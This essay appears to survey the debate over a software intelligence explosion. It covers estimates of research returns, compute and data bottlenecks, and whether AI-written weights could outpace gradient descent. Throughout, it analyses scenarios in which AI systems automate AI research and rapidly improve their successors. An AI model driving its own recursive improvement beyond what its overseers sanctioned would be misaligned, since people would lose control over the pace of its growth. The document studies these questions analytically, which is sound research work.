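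These gains can be large. According to Forethought, a single technique applied after the main training phase often improves performance in a particular area by the same amount as using five times more training computation, and occasionally a hundred times more. The cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, although cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for part of the drop.

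Davidson and Houlden caution that such gains may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. In that case, a long intelligence explosion would still need new training runs, which would have to get shorter as progress sped up.

### Estimates of *r*

The most useful data come from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and estimated that *r* was 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same approach gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but they vary widely and none is for language modelling.

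Forethought's best guess from this evidence was between 1 and 4. It lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the past gains came while researchers' computing power was growing quickly, and a software intelligence explosion would have to manage with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden later set out their own adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Reason | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
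| None | Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Add gains in ability | Efficient training can produce a more capable model as well as a cheaper one | 2.8 |
| Add work on finished models | Prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning bring further gains | 4 |
| Hold computing power for experiments fixed | Researchers in the past could run more experiments every year | 3 |
| Hold the scale of hardware fixed | Researchers in the past could look for easy ideas at each new scale | 1.7 |
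| Allow for progress up to 2030 | The easiest improvements will be gone | 1.2 |

The final estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It is close to the starting value only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Most of those adjustments are informed guesses, so the table is more useful for seeing what *r* depends on than for establishing that it is above 1.

Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates of *r* from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill studied three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. For two of the three subfields, there is therefore a real chance that *r* is below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in each subfield, which misses useful work in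 neighbouring fields and includes authors who contributed little. Ho and Whitfill consider the data and assumptions in this debate less reliable than most people realise, and call for experiments.

From these figures, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if *r* stayed the same and nothing else got in the way. They start from today's pace, with software doubling every 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. But they use a λ of 1.40, the average from the three subfields, which means doubling the number of researchers *more* than doubles the pace of progress. In Jones's theory, λ should be at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. With the same *r* and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years, and with Davidson and Houlden's 0.3 it would take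 about six. Uncertainty about how quickly an intelligence explosion would unfold therefore depends nearly as much on λ as on *r*.

Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea now has prominent supporters inside and outside the leading companies. But the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's argument, because Eth and Davidson are also co-authors.

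Cunningham and colleagues count both staff and computing power for experiments as research effort, and estimate that effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives a return to research of about 1. They find that for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or chips, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale of AI ability, must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

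Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point gained by recent models raises productivity by roughly 9 percent. Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points, and a 9 percent gain per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so the average over the period may understate the latest value. The threshold is also uncertain, and would fall to 11 percent if the return to research were 1.4 instead of 1.

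### How fast and how far

An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would begin with a jump in the pace of software progress, when AI takes over research, and end when software reaches some limit. Davidson and Houlden simulated the period in between. They assumed that AI would replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much labour. They expected software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, because experiments would still take computing power and many copies would duplicate one another's work.

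To estimate the limit, they compared AI training with human learning. They put the brain's computation over 30 years of learning at about 10^24 operations. If the first AI able to automate AI research took 10^28 operations to train, matching the brain would be a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. They expected further gains because AI could learn from more and better data than any person sees in a lifetime, and they estimated the total gain at 6 to 16 factors of ten. In the simulation, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

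Davidson and Houlden concluded there was about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of overall AI progress, at the recent pace, into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. They attribute half of recent progress to added computing power, so achieving three years of progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software improvements.

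They also put the chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027* at roughly 20 percent. That scenario is therefore at the fast end of their range, even though no AI in their model rewrites its own weights. They describe their estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its weakest part is the distance to the limit, because nobody has measured anything like it.

### More researchers or better ones

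In the growth model, better software increases the number of AI researchers but doesn't make them cleverer. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", and says that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains an important gap. The difference matters because, as Chan and colleagues point out, even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

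Ord answers his own objection by saying that the model gives something like a lower bound. AI researchers could always spend some of their time making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more than making it more efficient. If efficiency alone were enough for explosive growth, gains in intelligence could only add to it.

The reply is sound, but a lower bound supports the case for an explosion only if it is above the threshold. Davidson and Houlden estimated *r* for running costs alone, leaving out gains in ability, at between 1 and 2. In their main estimate they made two reductions to account for the fixed stock of chips, but they did not apply them to this range. Doing so would lower it to between about 0.4 and 0.8, which is below the threshold.

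The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on gains in ability, where the evidence is weakest. Davidson and Houlden doubled *r* to account for these gains, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of how productivity varies between people.

AI could also improve faster at AI research than at other things. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check quickly, such as making training code run faster. An AI that excelled at such work could keep speeding up its own development while its judgement in medicine or politics improved slowly. This would be a software intelligence explosion in a narrow sense, well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

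### What written weights would add

The growth equation doesn't depend on where the weights come from. If an AI learned to write them, this would enter the model as one more improvement in software, and each better design could become a working successor sooner. Forethought mentions only in passing that if chips became the main constraint, AI researchers might give up training and design their successors explicitly, as programmers wrote AI systems by hand before machine learning took over. Davidson and Houlden likewise mention hard-coded knowledge as one of several ways AI might eventually learn more efficiently than the brain.

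At *r* = 0.7, a method for writing weights that made AI software 32 times as efficient overnight would provide five doublings, but each later doubling would still take longer than the one before. The method could lead to an explosion only if it also kept making further improvements easier to find, for example by helping AI researchers understand why one design works better than another.

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates with or without AI-written weights, which would mainly affect its speed. Davidson and Houlden think that AI progress, averaged over a year, could become more than 10 times as fast as it is now, but not 30 times as fast without a major paradigm change. AI-written weights are one candidate for such a change, and AIs trained by gradient descent might be the first to get them to work.

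## The case that training on data will remain the way to make capable models

Sceptics expect gradient descent on data to produce a more capable model than an AI could by reasoning about the weights, given the same amount of computation. Few claim that an AI could never set weights by reasoning. Most of the sceptics' arguments are older than the 2026 experiments in weight-space programming, and several are replies to Yudkowsky's original idea of an AI that rewrites its own code.

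### What a gradient costs

When a network makes a prediction, it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass needs two such pairs of operations per weight, one to carry the error signal back to the previous layer and one to calculate the slope for the weight itself. A backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, and training on a token takes about as much as three forward passes. This is enough to calculate which way to move every weight.

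Without backpropagation, the simplest way to find a slope is to nudge one weight and run the network again. That is easy in the tripling network, but the largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion weights, so testing them one by one would take 379 billion extra forward passes. All 450,000 steps of its pre-training took as much computation as about 1.35 million such passes. Finding the slopes for a single step by nudging would take about 280,000 times as much computation as the entire pre-training run. Nudging all the weights randomly at once takes only one extra pass, but it shows only whether that combination of changes helped.

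An AI that writes weights would reason its way to an edit instead of testing weights one at a time, but reasoning also takes forward passes, one for each token. If the AI is as large as the model it is editing, the computation in one K2-Horizon training step would be enough for about 100 million tokens of reasoning. By Chan and colleagues' estimate of 500,000 tokens for a day of a researcher's work, that is 200 days of work. The computation in the whole of pre-training would be enough for about 250,000 years. The real figures would be lower, because chips are better at training than at generating text, as the engineer Jacob Cannell points out in the discussion below *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). Gradient descent is the better method if an AI that used the same computation to study and edit a network would end up with a worse model than training produces.

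### Predicting an edit without training

An AI that edits weights by reasoning can outperform gradient descent only if it can predict what an edit will do. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, disagreed about whether that is possible. One expected AI systems to learn to predict the effects of weight edits much as they had learned to predict how proteins fold, which would let them build new reasoning circuits directly. Another replied that nobody can know the right update without running the gradient computation, or something equivalent, on real data, and that predicting updates without that feedback seemed "fanciful". The first commenter answered that working out a protein's shape without simulating the physics sounds just as fanciful.

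The protein comparison shows that a trained predictor can sometimes replace a long simulation. But AlphaFold, the best-known example, was trained on well over 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured. A predictor of weight edits would need its own collection of edits with measured effects. Researchers can measure these effects with little computation in tiny networks, but for a leading model each measurement means running a huge network on many tasks. A predictor trained on one model's edits also might not work on the next model, because the same weight can have a different function after each training run.

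A third commenter accepted that direct editing might work, but doubted that it would take less computation than fine-tuning the model or giving it a suitable tool. This objection is better than the claim that prediction is impossible, because it still applies if the predictor works.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more specific reason for doubt in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). A network processes each token through a fixed number of layers, but learning can take millions of weight changes, each building on the last. Byrnes thinks a model with frozen weights cannot reproduce the result of such a process. He imagines training a language model on data that contains no linear algebra, then giving it several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. Nobody has run this experiment, but he predicts that the model could not develop the subject further, because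 it would have to work out every unfamiliar concept again for each token it wrote.

Byrnes was writing about what a model can learn from its prompt, but a similar limit could apply to an AI that tried to predict the outcome of a long training run without doing the training. His critics reply that a model can write notes and build on them, so its reasoning can have many more steps than it has layers. One of them also pointed to weight generators that produce an adapter in a single pass by estimating the result of the first few thousand steps of gradient descent. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. These generators still show that a network can learn to skip thousands of steps when the change is small, although training the generator also takes compute.

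### Where the content would come from

A model's weights contain a great deal of information, and an AI that wrote them directly would have to get that information from somewhere. The obstacle is knowing what to write, because outputting the weights would be easy. A two-byte weight can take 65,536 values, and many language models have more tokens than that in their vocabulary, so they could write each weight as a single token. At 1,000 tokens a second, a single stream would take about 32 years to write a trillion weights, but 100,000 parallel streams would take about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

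Researchers estimate how much a network can store by having it memorise facts that follow no pattern. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used facts with the form "Paris, capital of, France", but with the answers chosen at random so that learning one fact wouldn't help with another. The largest set had 49,920 facts, each with 16,640 possible answers. Picking one of those answers takes about 14 bits (14 yes-or-no questions), so the whole set contained about 700,000 bits. The smallest network that memorised all of it had about 320,000 weights, so it stored about 2.2 bits per weight. The six largest sets all gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight.

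*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a higher estimate of capacity, about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a lower one, about 0.8 for networks that memorised random labels. A trillion weights could hold 250 gigabytes of information at 2 bits per weight, 100 gigabytes at the lowest estimate and 450 at the highest. These totals are rough because all of the experiments used much smaller networks, but even the lowest is far more information than an AI could work out from a few general principles.

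An AI might be able to write a short program that builds the weights for abilities with a short description, such as addition. But no short program can produce the birthdays of a million people unless it reads them from somewhere. Kim's program, for instance, had to take its statistics from billions of tokens of text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise Wikidata, a public database of facts, although Basareh and colleagues suspect that longer training would lower the number.

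Written weights are therefore more promising for skills than for facts, many of which a designer could store in a database for the model to look up. How much this would help depends on how many of a large model's skills have short descriptions, which nobody knows.

Gradient descent is also a slow way to store facts. In earlier experiments that Basareh and colleagues describe, networks stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit per weight after seeing it 100 times. An AI that understood how a network stores facts might need to write each fact only once.

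An AI that writes weights could also copy knowledge from an existing model. The closest anyone has come to trying this at scale is reusing adapters. Raffel (2026), in *Updates, February 2026*, describes a year of trying to improve a general language model by merging adapters that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. His team mostly concluded that this could not compete with ordinary development. They spent another year reusing the adapters for particular tasks, and found that training a new one generally worked better, even with few examples. But the team did not know what the individual weights in the adapters did. An AI that could find a piece of knowledge in one network and rewrite it for another might do much better.

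A copy cannot contain facts that neither the old model nor the AI doing the copying has. Reasoning can add some knowledge without new data. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, gives the example of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. But they could not learn by reasoning alone whether a new drug works.

### The bitter lesson

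The history of AI gives sceptics another reason to expect training to win. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, and by a large margin. Chess programmers spent years encoding the judgement of strong players, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of moves. Learning and search later beat knowledge-based methods in Go, as learning did in speech recognition and computer vision.

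Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers keep building knowledge into their systems because it often helps during a typical research project. A few years later, computation is much cheaper, and a method that can use more of it overtakes the hand-built one. Weights written by an AI look like the most extreme kind of hand-building.

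Defenders of written weights can reply that the insight would come from an AI, not from people. Buying more chips could not make a laboratory's researchers think much faster, but it does let a company run more copies of an AI and let them think for longer, so the AI's insight grows with computation. An AI that reasons about weights would then be a general method that exploits computation, as gradient descent is, and Sutton's lesson would not be a reason to prefer one over the other.

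This answers the point about the falling cost of computation, but Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are too complicated for researchers to write down, and that researchers should instead build methods that can discover this complexity. An AI could keep track of far more detail than a person can. But it would have to understand ever larger networks to design them, whereas gradient descent can train a network of any size without anyone understanding it. Sutton's historical examples can't show which approach would work better, because people supplied the built-in knowledge in all of them.

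### Evolution and the missing reserve

Yudkowsky's comparison of evolution, brains and culture suggests that a sudden leap is possible whenever a faster optimiser takes over from a slower one. Some people in AI safety call this a "sharp left turn". The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human leap had a particular cause, which AI training lacks. His essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), starts with the point that what an animal learned used to matter little to later generations.

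Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Almost all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, and the species' genes change only slightly in the same time. Culture let people pass on part of what they learned. Because brains already learned quickly, progress could then speed up sharply without a better brain. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of the learning survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

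In AI development, gradient descent already does the fast learning, and the weights keep what is learned. Developers put most of their computation into training one large model, and comparatively little into an outer loop that searches for better designs. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. If so, a cleverer AI would have no large store of wasted learning to recover.

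Training each model from scratch wastes some of the work that went into its predecessors, but Pope points out that every leading model uses far more computation than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all of a model's predecessors together used only 11 percent as much as the model itself, so even perfect reuse would save little computation.

That argument depends on training runs continuing to grow. If each run is only twice as large as the last, the earlier runs together use as much computation as the new one. In a software intelligence explosion, with a fixed stock of chips, successive runs might not grow at all. After ten runs of equal size, the first nine would together have used nine times as much computation as the last. Copying knowledge from one model to the next would then be far more valuable than it was when Pope wrote.

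Critics have also questioned his account of human prehistory. Many animals learn by imitating their parents, so if passing on knowledge was valuable, it is odd that evolution made so little use of it for so long. Perhaps culture mattered because it started a new kind of search, in which ideas compete and combine across many minds. A similar leap in AI would then be harder to rule out, because nobody understands the human one well enough to say what it required.

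Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model for AI training, but thinks that Pope leaves out part of what made human progress possible. Besides exchanging ideas, people pick out the good ones, often without an experiment or a proof checker, and build on them. In January 2025, Byrnes thought that no publicly available model could do all this to any significant degree, so a large jump in capability might follow once one could.

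Today's models also lose what they learn from a prompt. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this loss to amnesia and suggests that methods for saving such learning in the weights may be close. There could be a lot of learning to save. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate more text in two days than the largest K2-Horizon model saw in its pre-training, but much of that text must repeat what OpenAI's models already know.

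Learning in the prompt has so far produced modest gains compared with those from culture. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), improving a model's prompt alongside its weights took as little as a third of the examples needed for reinforcement learning on the weights alone. Saving what models learn would make them better at learning from experience, which is different from writing weights without any experience.

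Pope still thinks that AI progress could become very fast, either because AI systems do AI research or because they seek out new training data. His argument is therefore compatible with Forethought's case for an intelligence explosion driven by gradient descent. It counts against expecting an AI to discover an enormously faster way to learn just because evolution once left one unused.

### Are brains and gradient descent near the limit?

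Cannell (2023) goes further in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, arguing that a dramatically better method probably doesn't exist. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution arrived at similar ways to build intelligence in distant branches of the animal kingdom. Deep learning researchers then arrived at much the same solution, large neural networks that learn from experience. According to Cannell, any reasonably flexible network of this kind becomes intelligent in proportion to the computation used to train it. A method many orders of magnitude better would have to be very hard to find for both evolution and human researchers to have missed it.

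He compares AI design with writing video games. Programmers learned nearly everything a new console could do within a few years of its release, and nobody, however clever, will get a modern game to run on a 1970s Atari. He thinks AI software is approaching a similar limit on today's chips.

If Cannell is right, every round of recursive self-improvement needs another training run, because new weights depend on the new design. To work out how fast an intelligence explosion could go, he estimated that human-level AI would take between 10^24 and 10^26 operations to train, and that all the high-end AI chips in the world, about a million in 2023, could do about 10^26 operations a day. At the top of his range, the first run would take all those chips about a day, and a successor that needed ten times as much computation would take more than a week. At the bottom, the first run would take about 17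 minutes. The world has far more AI chips now, though no single developer controls them all. An AI that could write weights would not need these runs. The calculation therefore adds nothing to the case against written weights, since it assumes Cannell's earlier claim that no method is much better than training.

Much of the reaction to that claim was about energy. Cannell had written that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency. The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil disputed this in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), and in the discussion Cannell accepted that he should have said the limits of conventional computation. Others replied that even if the brain is efficient, an AI can be much bigger because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Neither point is very relevant to written weights. The relevant efficiency is how much learning each operation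 achieves, and a brain could use very little energy per operation while needing far more operations than a better design would.

On that measure, Cannell's own figures leave room for improvement. He estimated that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime, and that GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as much without matching a human expert's ability to handle new problems. He attributes this to a trade-off in which developers can use the same amount of computation to train either a brain-sized network on one lifetime of experience or a much smaller network on many lifetimes. That would explain the extra data, but it also means that today's training methods still use data far less efficiently than a brain does.

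Davidson and Houlden started from a similar estimate of the brain's computation but reached the opposite conclusion, because they assumed that the first AI able to automate AI research might need 10,000 times as much. The comparison with the brain suggests that gradient descent is near its limit only if human-level AI takes about as much computation as a human lifetime, which is what Cannell predicted.

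The record since 2019 fits Cannell's view in one respect. He was arguing only against a sudden leap, and the large gains in training efficiency came from many separate improvements to the method. In a footnote, he also says that he has found potential for "perhaps a few" factors of ten of improvement himself, but that AI would need much of that just to become powerful.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superintelligence to come from a very different kind of AI that works more like a brain. He accepts that when a much better technology would be extremely profitable, someone has usually found it already, but he gives wheeled suitcases as an exception, since people could have made them long before they did. If he is right, Cannell is wrong about the limit, but training could still remain the way to make capable models, because a brain-like AI would also learn from experience.

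Cannell's *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (2021) gives a reason to take AI-designed networks seriously. He wrote that designing the circuits and algorithms of a mind is arguably more like playing Go than like dealing with the real world, because the problem lacks most of the world's complexity. People can bring only a fraction of their brainpower to such an unfamiliar task, so a specialised AI might overtake them at it long before AI overtakes them at everything else. That advantage would help an AI find better architectures and update rules, whether or not it could write the weights, but it would not supply the facts that a large model has to learn from data.

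## The case that compute, data and experiments set the pace

An AI that could write its successor's weights in an afternoon would still have to decide what to write and test whether it worked. That work may already take most of the resources. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and that experiments took the other 90 percent. If OpenAI had written its final models without using any computing power, it would have had only about 11 percent more for experiments. People who find such figures persuasive expect chips, data and testing to determine how fast AI progresses, however the weights are made.

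### When extra researchers stop helping

AI research needs thinking to produce ideas and computing power to test them. In a software intelligence explosion, the amount of thinking grows enormously while the stock of chips stays fixed. The pace of progress then depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher can often get an answer from a smaller experiment, but perhaps only up to a point.

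Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, and a company wants to get the same research done as cheaply as possible. It will use more computing power per researcher, and σ is the percentage increase. If σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other. If σ is below 1, each is of little use without the other. The standard formula for the research effort, *F*, that a company gets from computing power, *K*, and labour, *L*, is

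*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. At σ = 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ). With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, adding AI researchers has these effects:

| AI researchers | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
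| 1 million | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

At σ = 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the effort, because they all end up waiting for chips. But a value just below 1 would not be much of an obstacle at first. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting effort, so AI could improve a great deal before reaching it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ affects whether progress can keep accelerating in the growth model. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and the returns to software research, *r*, must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1, so with equal weights *r* must be above 2. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

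### One set of companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, covering each company's headcount, wages, computing power and the price of renting its chips. If computing power can easily replace researchers, companies should buy far more of it per employee when it becomes cheap relative to wages.

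The companies did this, and the first estimate of σ was 2.58. Taken at face value, that estimate means a shortage of chips would not stop a software intelligence explosion.

The second estimate accounts for the growing size of leading models. An experiment that was informative for GPT-2 might reveal little about a model thousands of times larger, so Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to full scale. They estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the theory allows. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

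The two answers come from the same spending data. Over the period, wages became a smaller share of what the companies spent on research. The first analysis uses the price of computation, which was falling quickly, so the companies appear to be switching to the cheaper input. The second uses the price of a full-scale experiment. Models grew so quickly that this price rose faster than wages, so the companies appear to be spending more on experiments because they could not do without them.

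The weakest data are for research computing power. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing power at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of full-scale experiments never changed. Using a fixed ratio also means that training computing power is part of both the outcome and the explanation in the second analysis. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

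The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. The second estimate never rises above 0.13 in their checks, but every check assumes the same ratio.

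Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. AI labour would make this experiment cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they could do with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

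In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) studied a different bottleneck, the research tasks that AI cannot yet do. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If it only learns to do more tasks, each task gets a smaller share of a fixed stock of chips. An explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both kinds of progress. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty, and an explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. He left out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so a serious shortage of computing power for either would lower that figure.

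### Would written weights reduce the need for experiments?

Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a number, *x*, for how much a company can learn from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is as informative as a full-size one, *x* is 1,000, and the company can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute that one full-size experiment would use. They treat *x* as fixed, but an AI that understood networks well enough to write their weights might raise it, because it could predict from a small test, or from reasoning alone, how a design would behave at full size.

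In the example with σ at 0.5, making each experiment ten times as informative would raise the ceiling on research effort from 2 to 20. Progress would stall at the new ceiling unless understanding kept improving. So written weights would remove the limit only if each generation of AI were better than the last at predicting what works.

Chan and colleagues list other ways around a shortage of chips, including experiments that use less computing power and research that needs no experiments. Researchers already use small models to forecast the performance of large ones, but some of the most important advances show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when it uses little. Forethought concedes that if software progress would be half as fast without growth in the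 computing power used for training, *r* would be half as large, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Davidson and Houlden's estimate of *r* already includes a similar reduction.

A written model might still need a full-scale test, but the test would not have to include training. Most of today's experiments are training runs, so the saving could be much larger than the 10 percent of computation that final runs use. For example, running the largest K2-Horizon model on 10 billion tokens of test questions would take less than 1/4,000 of the computation used to pre-train it. Even if every design needed testing at full size, a company could test thousands with the computation of one pre-training run, as long as writing the weights also took little computation.

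Sceptics can reply that test questions are a poor guide to whether a model is a better AI researcher. To find out, a company may have to let the model do research, which could take weeks, and the model's experiments would use computing power. The saving would also shrink if gradient descent had to finish what the AI had written, because each test would again include a training run.

Tests take time as well as chips. Ord shows that AI progress cannot head towards infinity at a finite date unless the time between generations rapidly approaches zero. If each new model needed two weeks of testing before it could design the next, there could be at most 26 generations a year, even if the weights appeared instantly. Progress could still be faster than exponential, but it could not head towards infinity at a finite date.

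### Data beyond the human record

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people had already written. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. If better models need more data, a faster way to make models would only make the shortage come sooner.

Forethought answered this argument in a 2026 essay on data bottlenecks. It reasoned that better software, by definition, gets the same ability from less data and computation, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. It therefore dismissed the concern that there would be too little data, but took two other problems more seriously.

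One limit is the quality of data. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work and build training exercises from software that people wrote. These methods can raise the quality of data only to about the level of the best people. To go further, AI would have to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by working on each one for a long time. AI can already do this where a computer can check the answer, but elsewhere it would be slower and more expensive.

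Forethought calls the other problem a "paradigm tax". Models work so well with the transformer partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. When an AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material. Adding a few AI-written papers to the next training run would not be enough, because today's models need far more examples than a person does to learn a new idea. As a result, an AI that matched human researchers on today's techniques could still fall behind them on techniques it invented.

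According to Forethought, both problems would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 4, 3 and 2.25 months. If the shortage of data makes each one take 50 percent longer, they take 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months, and progress still speeds up. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

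The reply is correct if, as it assumes, the handicap stays constant. If the handicap grew by half at each step, the same improvements would take 6, 6.75 and 7.6 months. This could happen if each new paradigm were harder to explain than the last, or if good training examples became harder to make as AI moved further beyond human ability. A reader of the essay raised a related doubt, that judging which ideas are promising in a fast-moving field may require learning from few examples. If so, acceleration might not be possible until AI can do that about as well as people.

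Written weights would help more with the paradigm tax than with the rest of the data problem. An AI that understood its invention and its own weights could write the new knowledge directly into them, without generating millions of practice examples. But to raise quality above the human level, it would still need to know what better work looked like.

After an intelligence explosion, AI companies would still lack data on how to do most jobs outside AI research. Forethought expects an explosion to produce AI that learns as efficiently as people and could therefore learn on the job. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience to study. But a company might refuse to share recordings that could help its competitors, and more efficient learning cannot make up for records that nobody kept.

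### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A child who grows up without human contact does not develop normal human abilities, however good the child's brain. In his view, most of what people can do comes from the language, books and tools that earlier generations left them, so improving the brain alone would soon bring little benefit because the surroundings would become the limit.

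Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since scientists build instruments and computers that help other scientists build better ones. Yet he judged that scientific progress had been roughly steady even as the number of scientists grew exponentially, because each field gets harder as it advances.

Yudkowsky's objection to the example of science is that the scientists' brains stayed the same throughout. On the environment, Forethought answers that a learning method can work outside the setting in which it developed. A trained chess network cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, a single learning method, mastered both games. The human way of learning evolved for life on the savanna but also works for string theory. If AI researchers found a much better learning method inside a data centre, it would probably work elsewhere too.

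This is a good reason to think a new learning method would transfer, but the resulting AI would still have to learn from its surroundings. For AI research, this is only a mild constraint, because the AI has access to an AI company's code, chips and experimental results. Chollet's objection is stronger against the claim that an AI could redesign itself in isolation and become superhuman at everything. It also applies to written weights, which would give an AI a better brain without changing its surroundings.

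### How strong is the loop now?

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam combines several of these limits into one estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that there is no sign of runaway acceleration, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain the current pace. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected support the last point. Staff at leading AI companies grew about two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

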